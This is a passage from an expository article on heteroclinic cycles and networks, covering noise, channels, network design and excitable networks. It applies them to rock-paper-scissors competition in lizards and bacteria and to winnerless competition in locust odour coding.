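The kind of noise matters as well as its strength. *A hierarchical heteroclinic network* (2018) simulates species that take turns within small cycles, while the small cycles take turns in a larger one. At both levels, the mean dwell time is linear in the logarithm of the noise strength, as the formula predicts. But the noise in these simulations effectively has a nonzero mean, so it acts partly like a small flow of immigrants. Noise that only multiplies each abundance by a random factor would not set a minimum abundance,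 because it leaves an abundance of zero at zero.

### The channel around the cycle

Noise or a small change to the equations can break the exact connections between the saddles, but the trajectory may still pass near the saddles in the same order. This behaviour can be defined using a small ball around each saddle and a thin tube around each connection. The system has a stable heteroclinic channel if every trajectory from some open set of starting states stays inside the balls and tubes for some length of time and visits the balls in order. Rodrigues (2017) uses this definition in *Attractors in Complex Networks*, along with an earlier theorem that the channel is robust, meaning that an open set of neighbouring equations also has one, even though the exact cycle is fragile.

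The theorem requires that, at every saddle, the weakest contraction is faster than the strongest expansion. Each passage then brings the trajectory closer to the cycle, as in the May-Leonard example, so almost nothing is left of one disturbance when the next arrives. Deviations from the cycle therefore do not build up as timing errors do.

A channel gives a sequence something like a basin of attraction, since many starting states lead to the same sequence. However, the definition covers only a finite time, and Rodrigues warns that the channel may be transient. The trajectory could follow the whole sequence and then leave the channel.

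### A laser that takes turns

Koch, Gallemí and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete time crystals and heteroclinic switching in actively mode-locked semiconductor lasers*, found the same behaviour in a model of a laser. In these lasers, short pulses of light circulate round a ring. A modulator in the ring lets light through most easily at regular moments, several times per round trip, and each of these moments makes a slot for one pulse. The pulses compete for the same supply of energy. Koch and colleagues set out to explain why every second pulse had vanished under some conditions in an earlier experiment.

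It attributes this to the modulator running slightly too fast for the ring. The pulses lag behind the moments of best transmission and lose light. If some of them disappear, the rest grow stronger, which shifts them earlier, back towards those moments.

Koch and colleagues simplified the problem to a ring with four slots and derived equations for the strength and position of each pulse. A completely dark slot stays dark, just as an absent species stays absent. As the energy supply increases, the stable pattern changes from one lit slot to two and then to all four. Between the energy ranges for one and two lit slots, no fixed pattern is stable.

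In a simulation in that range, one slot was bright for a long time while the other three were almost dark, then another slot took over, and so on through all four. Without noise, the period kept growing, and the dark slots came close to zero in the run of ten million time units. With weak white noise, the period settled at a finite value. In a separate calculation, the researchers followed a repeating solution as they changed the energy supply. Its period rose from about 40 to about two million as the solution approached the point where the cycle forms.

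They also argue that a real laser would have a second source of regularity. Each pulse has faint tails that reach into the neighbouring slots, so no slot is ever completely dark. The simplified equations leave these tails out, and the study did not simulate their effect on the switching.

The evidence for a heteroclinic cycle here is indirect. Koch and colleagues rejected a very slow limit cycle as an alternative because the period showed no sign of settling, but they did not prove that the heteroclinic connections exist. They also did not measure the switching in a laser. The earlier experiment used a ring more than a hundred times longer than the one in the model and tuned its modulator to the 72nd resonance instead of the fourth.

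### Two exits from one saddle

In the laser model and the May-Leonard model, the system has only one cycle to follow. A heteroclinic network joins several cycles together, so at least one saddle has more than one exit. The standard example, due to Kirk and Silber, has four saddles and two cycles:

1 → 2 → 3 → 1  and  1 → 2 → 4 → 1.

The cycles share the connection from saddle 1 to saddle 2, and from there the system must go on to either saddle 3 or saddle 4. The four coordinates can again stand for the abundances of four species. Let y₃ and y₄ be the abundances of species 3 and 4 when the system arrives at saddle 2, as fractions of the level h at which a stay ends. Both species grow exponentially, at rates e₃ and e₄, and the first to reach h takes over. Species 3 takes (1/e₃) ln(1/y₃) to reach h and species 4 takes (1/e₄) ln(1/y₄), so the outcome depends on the growth rates and on the direction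 from which the system arrives.

Suppose e₃ is 0.4 and e₄ is 0.2. Species 4 then wins only if y₃ is less than the square of y₄. If y₄ is 0.01, for example, y₃ has to be below 0.0001. Only about 0.3% of arrivals with both abundances below 0.01 meet this condition, and only about 0.003% of those with both below 0.0001 do. The arrivals that meet it form a thin cusp that narrows towards the connection but never disappears.

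A cycle in such a network therefore cannot attract every state close to it, so it cannot be asymptotically stable, as Castro and Lohse (2014) point out in *Stability in simple heteroclinic networks in R^4*. At best, it can be predominantly asymptotically stable, which means that the share of nearby states it attracts tends to 100% as the neighbourhood shrinks. Rodrigues proved that, under certain conditions, the cycle that takes the fastest exit at every saddle generically has this property.

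Castro and Lohse show that trajectories in the Kirk-Silber network need not settle on the cycle through the faster exit. For some rates, that cycle attracts almost no nearby states, and most end up on the other cycle. Neither cycle is then predominantly asymptotically stable, although the network as a whole is.

For example, suppose species 4 grows at rate 0.2 and declines at rate 0.2, while every other species grows at 0.4 and declines at 0.8. The system first arrives at saddle 2 with y₃ = 10⁻³ and y₄ = 10⁻⁴.

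| Arrival at saddle 2 | Species 3 starts at | Time it needs | Species 4 starts at | Time it needs | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10⁻³ | 17 | 10⁻⁴ | 46 | 3 |
| Second | 10⁻²⁴ | 138 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 132 | 4 |

Species 3 wins easily the first time. It then loses the lead to species 1 and declines steeply throughout the long stay at saddle 1, while species 4 declines far more gently. By the second arrival, species 3 is too far behind for its faster growth to make up the difference, and from then on the system always goes to 4.

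Rodrigues's theorem does not apply to this example because species 4 declines more slowly than the other species grow. Rodrigues also excludes the Kirk-Silber network because a two-dimensional sheet of trajectories, rather than a single one, leads from saddle 2 to saddle 3.

### Noise and memory at the fork

Noise reverses the outcome of this example, so that the faster exit, to species 3, wins almost every time instead of losing in the long run to the slower exit, to species 4. Noise of size 10⁻⁶, again as a fraction of h, prevents species 3 from falling to 10⁻²⁴. Once the system has gone round through saddle 3, both species arrive at saddle 2 with abundances of around 10⁻⁶. Species 3 then needs about 35 time units to take over, and species 4 about 69. Species 4 wins only if chance leaves species 3 at around 10⁻¹² or lower, which occurs a few times in a million visits.

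When the system does go to saddle 4, it becomes much more likely to go there again at the next choice. Species 4 has just been dominant, and during the stay of about 35 time units at saddle 1 it declines only to about 10⁻³, a thousand times the noise level. At saddle 2 it then needs about 35 time units to grow, the same as species 3, so the odds are roughly even. The probability of going to saddle 4 is therefore a few in a million if the system last went to saddle 3, and about a half if it last went to saddle 4.

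Comparing the contraction rate c with the expansion rate e indicates when to expect a memory of earlier choices. While the system waits at a saddle for a time of (1/e) ln(1/ε), the previous leader declines to about ε^(c/e). If c is larger than e, the previous leader falls below the noise level ε, and the noise erases any trace of it. If c is smaller than e, the trace stays above the noise and can influence the next choice. *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (Ashwin and Postlethwaite, 2013) reports both cases in simulations. In some networks, the next state depended only on the current one, so the sequence was a Markov process. In others, it also depended on the last few states, which the paper attributes to "lift-off" of the trajectories.

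The memory persists when the noise is weaker. At a noise level of 10⁻¹², species 4 in the example would return to the fork at 10⁻⁶, a million times the noise, and the odds would still be even. In their 2024 review, *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation*, Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite also note that noisy networks can retain a memory of previous visits even in the limit of low noise.

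The noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space* (2015), a later paper by Ashwin and Postlethwaite, simulates a Kirk-Silber network with unequal noise. Stays at the saddle with two exits were shorter than at the other three, because an escape through either exit ends the stay. With no memory and growth rates of 0.4 towards saddle 3 and 0.2 towards saddle 4, the two exits would be about equally likely if the noise were 10⁻⁶ towards saddle 3 and about 10⁻³ towards saddle 4.

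Their next paper, *Quantifying noisy attractors* (2016), treats the exits from a state as independent escape processes, where the first escape to occur determines the next state. It gives numerical evidence that this works when the noise is weak. It also conjectures that one can choose the noise amplitudes to approximate a Markov process with prescribed transition probabilities and mean times spent in each state.

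An outside input can determine the next state, just as a chance disturbance can. In the example with noise of size 10⁻⁶, a push of slightly more than 10⁻³ towards species 4 is usually enough if it comes just as the system arrives at saddle 2. Halfway through the stay, the push has to be about 0.03 because species 3 has had time to grow. The system is therefore most sensitive to inputs at the start of a stay, even though it looks most settled then.

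Engineers have used this sensitivity. The 2024 review by Ashwin and colleagues describes a crawling robot that uses stable heteroclinic channels to produce a rhythm whose period varies with sensor input. Another group used a heteroclinic network to control a robot that had to categorize what it perceived, and found that such a controller can make discrete decisions about a continuously changing environment.

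### From a diagram to equations

Finding which networks a system contains can be laborious. In *Heteroclinic networks in an ensemble of generalized Lotka-Volterra elements* (2025), Korotkov, Syundyukova and colleagues studied just four coupled elements with two coupling constants. They found 21 possible heteroclinic cycles among the states in which every element is fully on or fully off. Depending on the constants, some of these cycles join to form one of six networks, each containing between six and fourteen cycles.

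Ashwin and Postlethwaite's 2013 paper goes in the opposite direction. It starts from a directed graph, a diagram of states and arrows, and constructs equations whose heteroclinic network has that shape. The simpler of its two methods, the simplex method, gives each state i its own coordinate xᵢ and uses the equations

xⱼ′ = xⱼ(1 − Σxᵢ² + Σaᵢⱼxᵢ²).

State i is the point where xᵢ is 1 and all other coordinates are 0. Near this point, a small xⱼ grows at the rate aᵢⱼ. To include an arrow from i to j, one makes aᵢⱼ positive and aⱼᵢ negative. In the plane of these two coordinates, i is a saddle, j is a sink, and a trajectory leads from i to j. Coefficients with no corresponding arrow are negative, and the coefficients aᵢᵢ are zero. The Kirk-Silber network therefore has five positive coefficients and seven negative ones. The rates in the worked example above are one possible choice. The rule that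 a zero coordinate stays zero protects the connections, as in the May-Leonard model.

The diagram cannot contain an arrow from a state to itself, or arrows both from i to j and from j to i. With such a pair, both coefficients would be positive and each state would be unstable towards the other. The system would settle at a mixture of the two in their common plane instead of moving from one to the other.

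The second construction, the cylinder method, allows two-way arrows. It places the states along a line, at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds a coordinate for each arrow. When the system leaves a state, the coordinate for one of the outgoing arrows grows, moves the position along the line to the next state, and then decays. The position records the last state visited. This requires a larger state space, with one dimension for each arrow and one for the line.

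Neither method guarantees that the network attracts all nearby trajectories. A simplex network with a fork cannot be asymptotically stable by itself, because some trajectories leave the fork in directions between the intended exits. Ashwin and Postlethwaite conjecture that a larger network containing all these trajectories and some extra equilibria can be asymptotically stable. The extra equilibria did not seem to affect the behaviour in their simulations, but Ashwin and Postlethwaite had no proof of this.

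### States that need a push

In an excitable network, each state is weakly stable rather than a saddle. The system returns to it after a small disturbance and moves on to another state after a larger one. The threshold of a connection from one state to another is the smallest displacement from the first state that sends the system to the second. (Strictly, the threshold is a limit, and displacements just above it are enough.) A heteroclinic connection has a threshold of zero.

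Without disturbance, an excitable network settles into one of its states and stays there, so each state is an attractor even under the strict definition. The network moves through a sequence of states only when inputs or noise disturb it.

Excitable networks avoid the fragility of heteroclinic ones, because a stable equilibrium survives small changes to the equations without any symmetry or "zero stays zero" rule. They also help with the conflict between responding to weak signals and ignoring noise, which Ashwin and colleagues discuss in their review. If the threshold lies above the usual noise and below the usual input, the network can do both. In earlier work, Ashwin and Postlethwaite used such a network to construct a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The machine can respond to arbitrarily weak inputs, although weak inputs make it very slow.

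Noise alone will eventually push the system over any threshold, but the time this takes depends on the noise much more strongly than the time spent at a saddle does. With e = 0.4, halving the noise lengthens a stay at a saddle by only 1.7 time units. In standard escape theory, the waiting time at a stable state grows exponentially with the inverse square of the noise, so halving the noise quadruples the exponent.

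The lengths of the stays are also distributed differently. *Quantifying noisy attractors* describes them as roughly log-normal for noisy heteroclinic cycles and as having exponential tails for excitable cycles. With an exponential tail, a system that has already stayed a long time is no closer to leaving than before. Even so, the 2024 review describes the two kinds of noisy network as hard to tell apart from the data they produce, and treats the choice between them as a modelling decision.

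### Networks of networks

In *Design of Hierarchical Excitable Networks*, von der Gracht and Lohse (2026) extend the simplex method to sequences with two levels. They start from several diagrams, each showing a network of states and the transitions between them, and one further diagram showing the transitions between networks. The system can then repeat one sequence of states for a while and later switch to another. Researchers had studied similar hierarchies before, but von der Gracht and Lohse know of no earlier systematic way to construct them.

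A set of driving coordinates follows the top-level diagram, and each lower-level network has coordinates of its own. A smooth switch, b, connects the levels. It equals 1 when the driving coordinates are at the state that stands for a given network, and 0 when they are far from it. The growth rate of each coordinate in that network is

b × (its growth rate under the simplex method) − (1 − b).

The network runs as it would alone while b is 1, and all its coordinates decay towards zero while b is 0. The lower level does not feed back to the driving coordinates, so what happens inside a routine cannot affect when the system leaves it.

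Von der Gracht and Lohse prove that this works for any collection of diagrams without self-arrows or two-way arrows. The lower-level networks are heteroclinic. The connections between them are excitable with a threshold of zero, because some states arbitrarily close to one network lead to the next. These connections are not heteroclinic, since a trajectory followed backwards in time goes to infinity instead of converging to the network it came from. Forwards in time, the behaviour looks the same as for a heteroclinic connection.

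In one of their simulations, without noise, the top level cycled through three networks: two loops of three states that ran in opposite directions, and a Kirk-Silber network. When the Kirk-Silber network first became active, the system went once round the cycle through state 3, then switched to the cycle through state 4. It stayed with that cycle each later time the network was active.

The researchers had to adjust the speeds of the two levels to obtain this result. They slowed the driving coordinates by a factor of 10 and made the active networks run 200 times faster than in the original equations. Without such an adjustment, the top level may move on before the lower level has made a single transition, so some transitions in the diagram never occur even though the equations contain them.

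## Cyclic competition among species

The May-Leonard equations describe three competing species, so ecology is an obvious place to look for a heteroclinic cycle outside mathematics. Biologists have found several cases in which each of three types beats one rival and loses to the other. The best known involve three types of male in a Californian lizard and three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Both are called rock-paper-scissors, but neither appears to be an attracting heteroclinic cycle.

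### Three meanings of rock-paper-scissors

The name can refer to any of three things:

1. Cyclic dominance in pairwise contests. When only two types are present, one displaces the other, and the three results form a loop.
2. Sustained oscillation around coexistence. All three types persist, and their shares rise and fall in turn around some mixture.
3. An attracting heteroclinic cycle. Each stay brings the population closer to consisting of a single type.

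Cyclic dominance among species does not imply sustained oscillations or a heteroclinic cycle. In the May-Leonard model with α = 0.6, the same species wins each pairwise contest whether β is 1.2, 1.4 or 1.8, but the three species settle into stable coexistence at 1.2, follow closed orbits at 1.4 and approach the heteroclinic cycle at 1.8. A steady rhythm does not rule out a heteroclinic cycle, because noise gives that cycle a steady pace too. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing whether the state with all three species present attracts or repels, and how close the population comes to losing a species.

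### The side-blotched lizard

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males hold no territory; they look like females and sneak matings in other males' territories. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males sneak matings with females in orange males' territories, and blue males keep yellow males away from their mates.

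Sinervo and Lively described this system in a 1996 paper, which Hilbe (2025) reproduces in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. From 1991 to 1995 they mapped the home ranges of between 62 and 127 males a year on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. For each male, they counted the females he had to himself and his share of those he divided with others. They then estimated how this count changed with each neighbour of a given colour. For each orange neighbour in 1992, a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 females, while a yellow male's share of females rose by 0.54. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour. Blue was at a high in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

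The neighbour effects are good evidence of cyclic dominance, although Sinervo and Lively measured them with all three colours present. The changes in frequency cover only one cycle, which is too short to show that the oscillation continues.

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used a much longer record, a yearly census from 1990 to 2013, to estimate how well each colour does against each of the others. They measured success by the number of sons that survive to adulthood instead of by access to females. Their model reproduces the observed oscillations of four to five years. It also implies that each colour does worst when it is common, so both of the other colours could invade an all-orange, all-blue or all-yellow population.

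This rules out a cycle of the May-Leonard type, in which each single-species state must resist one of the two invaders. In the estimated model, the population instead approaches a stable mixture of 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. The oscillation around this mixture would die away within a few years if conditions stayed constant, but summer heat and population density shift the equilibrium every year, and these shifts do much to sustain the oscillation. Friedman and colleagues describe the lizards as chasing "an erratic moving target".

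More recent work has undermined a premise of both studies, that three variants of one gene produce the three colours. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) compared the DNA of 44 orange, 45 blue and 20 yellow males. It found only two variants, O and B, in a region that regulates a gene involved in making pigments and neurotransmitters. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, while 42 of the 45 blue males and 16 of the 20 yellow males had at least one copy of B. No third variant distinguished the yellow males.

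Corl and colleagues propose that a male with a B copy turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory falls vacant. In 14 years of field surveys, blue and yellow also tended to rise and fall together, as expected if the two colors share a gene.

The new genetics doesn't change the competition among the three mating strategies, but Friedman's estimates would have to be redone. It also makes a heteroclinic cycle even less plausible. The sons of an all-yellow population could turn blue, so the system has no invariant all-yellow state to visit.

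### Three strains of *E. coli*

In 2002, researchers at Stanford and Yale published a laboratory experiment with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain produces the toxin colicin, the second is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant, but its resistance slows its growth. In liquid culture, the resistant strain went through 0.59 doublings for each doubling of the sensitive strain, and 1.91 for each doubling of the producer. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer.

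The researchers grew all three together in three environments and moved them to fresh medium every day for a week, or about 66 generations.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Strains still detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Static plate | Pressed once onto velvet and from there onto a new plate, which preserves the spatial pattern | All three |
| Mixed plate | Pressed several times at different angles, which scrambles the pattern | Resistant only |
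| Flask | A sample of shaken broth | Resistant only |

Since the mixed plate gave the same result as the flask, the difference must come from the mixing, not the liquid. Photographs of the static plates show patches of the resistant strain advancing into patches of the producer, and the producer advancing into the sensitive strain. In the researchers' simulation of a mixed population, the producer wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producer. The sequence ended there because only the sensitive strain could have displaced the resistant one.

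The growth tests establish cyclic dominance more directly than the lizard data do, but the producers' advantage over sensitive cells depends on how many producers are nearby. In the simulation, a sensitive cell dies with probability 1/4 at each update if there is no producer nearby, and this probability rises by 3/4 times the share of nearby sites that producers occupy. A producer dies with probability 1/3. Sensitive cells therefore die faster than producers only if producers occupy more than a ninth of the neighbourhood. Each cell on the simulated plate has eight neighbours, so a single producing neighbour is enough. In a well-mixed flask, a few producers among many sensitive cells would die out. *Spatial structure*, a recent review of microbial communities, notes that producers rarely thrive at low densities when the environment is well mixed.

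A well-mixed population of sensitive cells thus resists invasion by small numbers of either rival. In the simulation, this all-sensitive state is an attractor, not a saddle, so the well-mixed system has no heteroclinic cycle even though the pairwise contests form a loop. On the static plates, the strains displaced one another locally while all three remained abundant overall. A week of data is too short to show a sustained oscillation.

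Coexistence on a plate is not by itself evidence of cyclic dominance. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* simulated colonies of the same three kinds of bacteria spreading outwards, and all three could persist even if the producer grew fastest, which breaks the cycle. But the cycle does seem to occur outside the dish. The review *Systems biology of lactic acid bacteria* describes a follow-up in which researchers gave each mouse one of the three strains, caged the mice together, and again found rock-paper-scissors dynamics.

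### Why a finite population leaves the cycle

In the earlier worked example, the scarcest species soon fell below one individual, and a species that reaches zero cannot breed its way back. A larger population delays this surprisingly little. If an abundance of 1 stands for N individuals, a displaced species, which declines at the rate c from the level h, is down to its last individual after

T = (1/c) ln(hN).

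For a billion individuals, with c = 0.8 and h = 0.1, T is 23 time units. The first two stays last only 10 and 20, so the first extinction comes during the third, about 53 time units after the start, when species 2 leads and species 3 dies out. Species 1 still displaces species 2, but then keeps the habitat for good, because only species 3 could have displaced it. A population a billion times larger would lose its first species after about 119 time units, little more than twice as long.

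Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, set out how the mean time to extinction depends on population size in three cases:

- If coexistence is stable, the time grows exponentially with N.
- If the species follow closed orbits, it grows as a power of N.
- If the population approaches states in which a species is missing, as it does on an attracting heteroclinic cycle, the time grows only as the logarithm of N.

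In every case, some species will eventually go extinct by chance. But when coexistence is stable and the population is large, this takes so long that it hardly matters.

Prompted by the flask experiment, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) studied closed orbits in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*. In their model, two random individuals meet and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. Without chance effects, the product of the three types' population shares stays constant and the population follows the same orbit forever. In a finite population of N individuals, random encounters push the population from one orbit to another until one type dies out. One of the two remaining types then eliminates the other. Dobrinevski and Frey show that when the three contests run at equal rates, the product's expected value shrinks at rate 3/N, which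 makes the time to extinction proportional to N.

The weakest competitor is not necessarily the first to go extinct. Suppose that A beats B at only half the rate at which B beats C and C beats A. The equilibrium mixture is then 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, instead of a third each. A's weakness leaves more of B, which keeps down C, the only species that beats A. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* finds that the least competitive species tends to have the largest population and the lowest risk of extinction. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes a later bacterial system suited to testing this, with three engineered strains of *E. coli*. Each strain makes a different toxin and is immune to the toxin of the strain it is supposed to beat.

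A type is less likely to die out if another type can produce it. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. With three gene variants, one for each colour, the population lost a variant in 91% of trials. When there were two variants and 40% of the males carrying B turned yellow, it lost one in only 3%. Yellow males can disappear from such a population for a season and return the next, as long as the B variant survives.

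### Local dispersal and the mobility threshold

The static plates suggest that all three types can survive if individuals interact only with their neighbours. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) worked out how much individuals can move before this coexistence is lost. They simulated a version of the May-Leonard model on a square grid, where each site is empty or holds one individual. Individuals kill neighbours of the type they dominate, reproduce into empty neighbouring sites, and move by hopping to an empty site or swapping places. The mobility M is proportional to the fraction of the habitat that one individual explores per unit of time.

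With equal rates of killing and reproduction, the outcome changes sharply at a critical mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. As the grid gets larger, the probability that two species have died out after a time proportional to the number of sites tends to zero below this value and to one above it. Above the critical mobility, each species is equally likely to be the survivor.

At low mobility, the three species form rotating spiral waves in which each chases the next. Different parts of the habitat are at different stages of the cycle, so a species that has almost disappeared from one place soon returns from another. These returns have much the same effect as the small flow of immigrants that stops the slowing in the May-Leonard model. The width of the spirals grows with the square root of the mobility. At the threshold mobility, the spirals outgrow the habitat, and the whole population goes through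 the cycle in step until two species are extinct.

This grid model is the only system in this section whose well-mixed version has an attracting heteroclinic cycle. On the grid, the cycle becomes a sustained oscillation at each location, and the species coexist overall.

For *E. coli* on a dish 10 centimetres across, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. The bacteria can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar and much less in firmer agar, so an experimenter could test the prediction by changing only the agar. The threshold is proportional to the habitat's area, so it should be four times as high in a dish twice as wide. It also depends on how fast the species reproduce.

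### Changed numbers and missing types

To test how lizard populations respond to a change in their mix of colours, Friedman and colleagues stocked three outcrops in 1999 with the offspring of laboratory crosses, chosen so that a different colour was the most common on each. Within ten generations, the three populations were cycling roughly in step with the undisturbed one. According to their model, even a population with two colours at only 10% each would return to the stable mixture within five to eight years under average conditions. The experiment is limited as evidence of recovery because all four populations had the same weather, which would tend to synchronise them anyway. It also never reduced any colour's share below about 16%.

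Lizard populations do not readily recover a lost colour. Corl and colleagues report that the species has lost its three-colour system eight times across its range, and Friedman and colleagues link such losses to cooler climates. If the new genetics is right, yellow could in principle return to a population that still has blue males. An all-orange population has no B variant left and would need migrants or a new mutation to regain the other colours. Whether a lost bacterial strain can return also depends on which strain it is. The 2002 experiment ended after a week because resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain, so a lost resistant strain could return by mutation. A lost producer could not return by itself, because the other strains lack the toxin genes.

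By Flint's measure of robustness, these systems can withstand a large change in the numbers of any type, provided that some of each type remain. The margin is the population of the rarest type. On an attracting heteroclinic cycle, this margin shrinks with each stay near a state, so a smaller disturbance can end the sequence as the system approaches its attractor.

The arrival of a new type can be just as destructive. Common wall lizards in Europe also have three throat colours: white, yellow and orange. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) reports that a newly evolved form is eliminating gene variants for the alternative colours that had persisted for millions of years. This aggressive form, nicknamed "Hulk", is spreading from the area around Rome. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years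 of color diversity to disappear* (2026), data from 220 populations consistently show that yellow and orange throats vanish where it arrives, leaving mostly or only white ones. It is doubtful that these three colours ever competed in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, since *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* found no difference between males of different colours in mating behaviour or use of space. But any coexistence that depends on each type doing well when rare is vulnerable to a newcomer that changes which type beats which.

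## Winnerless competition in neural circuits

When a locust smells a constant odour, the activity in the first odour-processing centre of its brain keeps changing, and it follows much the same sequence each time the locust smells that odour. To explain this, the neuroscientist Gilles Laurent, the physicist Mikhail Rabinovich and their colleagues proposed that groups of nerve cells take part in winnerless competition, as the species in the May-Leonard model do, and that the odour determines the order in which the groups become active.

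### A constant odour and a changing response

This centre is the antennal lobe, which Laurent, Stopfer and colleagues (2001) describe in detail in *Odor Encoding as an Active, Dynamical Process*. In a locust, about 90,000 receptor neurons feed into 830 projection neurons, which carry the lobe's output to the rest of the brain. About 300 local neurons connect the projection neurons with one another, mainly by inhibition. A single odour probably excites at most a fifth of the projection neurons.

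The response has a fast part and a slow part. Neurons that are active together tend to fire in a shared rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second. Each neuron also goes through longer periods of firing and silence, in a pattern that depends on both the neuron and the odour. The group of active neurons therefore keeps changing, and Laurent and colleagues report that the patterns rarely settle or repeat in the few seconds before the receptors adapt.

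Winnerless competition is a theory of the slow activity patterns, but the best behavioural evidence in the 2001 review concerns the fast shared rhythm. Researchers treated the antennal lobes of honeybees with picrotoxin, which blocks fast inhibition and disrupts this rhythm. The bees could still learn an odour and tell it from a very different one, but they confused it with a similar one. In locusts, the same drug leaves the slow patterns almost intact. The experiment therefore shows that bees need the rhythm for fine distinctions, but does not show whether they use the slow sequence.

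The sequence also depends on experience. The first puff of an unfamiliar odour produces the strongest response, with little temporal structure. Over the next five to ten puffs, the firing rates fall by half and a reproducible pattern emerges. The theory describes only the response to an odour that has become familiar.

### The model

Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona (2002), in *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, write the firing rate aᵢ of neuron i, or of a small group of synchronised neurons, as

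aᵢ′ = aᵢ[σᵢ − aᵢ − Σρᵢⱼaⱼ] + Sᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other neurons. These are generalized Lotka-Volterra equations, the family to which the May-Leonard model belongs. The coupling ρᵢⱼ is the strength with which neuron j inhibits neuron i. The switch σᵢ is +1 if the odour excites neuron i and −1 if it doesn't, and Sᵢ is a direct input current.

Without an odour, every σᵢ is −1 and all the neurons fall silent. An odour makes the silent state unstable for the neurons it excites, and the couplings determine what happens next. Suppose all the couplings have the same value ρ. If ρ is below 1, all N excited neurons settle at the same rate, 1/(1 + ρ(N − 1)). If ρ is above 1, one neuron silences the rest and stays active. More generally, if the two neurons in every pair inhibit each other equally, the network has an energy that can only decrease, like the height of the ball in syrup,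 so it always comes to rest.

A lasting sequence requires asymmetric inhibition. While neuron j leads with a rate of 1, another excited neuron i grows at the rate 1 − ρᵢⱼ, so it can take over only if ρᵢⱼ is below 1. Afraimovich and colleagues consider networks in which each leader inhibits its successor weakly and all the others strongly. They prove that the condition for three species carries over to any number of neurons: the heteroclinic cycle attracts nearby states if the product of the ratios (ρᵢⱼ − 1)/(1 − ρⱼᵢ), taken over each neuron i and its successor j, exceeds 1. (The theorem also assumes certain relations among the strengths of the strong couplings.)

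Locust anatomy gives this assumption some support. Laurent and colleagues found no evidence that a projection neuron and the local neuron inhibiting it form a direct reciprocal pair. Such pairs could silence a projection neuron as soon as it became active, instead of passing the activity on.

### Changing the input changes the sequence

An odour can affect the sequence in two ways. It determines which projection neurons take part, and it excites the local neurons, which changes the effective inhibition between projection neurons.

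Suppose a network of four neurons has a coupling of 0.6 from neuron 1 to 2, from 2 to both 3 and 4, and from 3 and 4 back to 1, and that every other coupling is 1.8. While one neuron is active, an inactive neuron's activity grows at the rate 0.4 if the coupling to it from the active neuron is 0.6, and declines at the rate 0.8 if that coupling is 1.8. These are the same rates as in the earlier worked example with three species.

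| Odour | Neurons it excites | Effect on the couplings | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | None | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | None | 1 → 2 → 4 → 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | Exchanges weak and strong inhibition among 1, 2 and 3 | 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 |

Under odour A, neuron 4 cannot follow neuron 2, because its growth rate is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. Odour B excludes neuron 3 in the same way. Odour C excites the same neurons as odour A, but neuron 1 now inhibits neuron 3 weakly and neuron 2 strongly, so the order reverses. Average firing rates alone could not distinguish A from C. An odour that excited all four neurons without changing the couplings would give neuron 2 two possible successors, as in the Kirk-Silber network.

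The direct currents Sᵢ have been zero so far. Without them, small random differences at the onset of the odour determine which neuron leads first, so the neurons would take the lead in the same order on every trial but from varying starting points. Unequal currents can give the same neuron a head start every time. They also act like a small flow of immigrants in the May-Leonard model. Afraimovich and colleagues show that suitable small disturbances of this kind replace the heteroclinic cycle with a stable limit cycle close to it, which is then the model's attractor under a constant odour.

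In *Sensory Coding with Dynamically Competitive Networks*, Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues simulated a related circuit of three neurons that also excite one another. Changing the strengths of the three inputs markedly changed the pattern of activity. They obtained similar switching with neurons that fire individual spikes, where each saddle is a repeating orbit instead of an equilibrium.

### Comparison with memories stored as fixed points

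The familiar alternative is the Hopfield network, in which each memory is a stable equilibrium. Learning adjusts the connections so that each pattern to be recognised has its own equilibrium. A new input only sets the starting state, and the network moves to the equilibrium whose basin contains that state. This allows it to complete a corrupted pattern, but its state stops changing once it reaches the equilibrium.

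In winnerless competition, the input changes the network's equations for as long as it lasts. The resulting trajectory represents the odour, and the network returns to rest when the odour stops. Laurent and colleagues argue that this reconciles two conflicting requirements. The starting state quickly stops mattering, because contraction near the saddles brings trajectories from different starting states together, but slightly different odours can still produce trajectories that move steadily apart.

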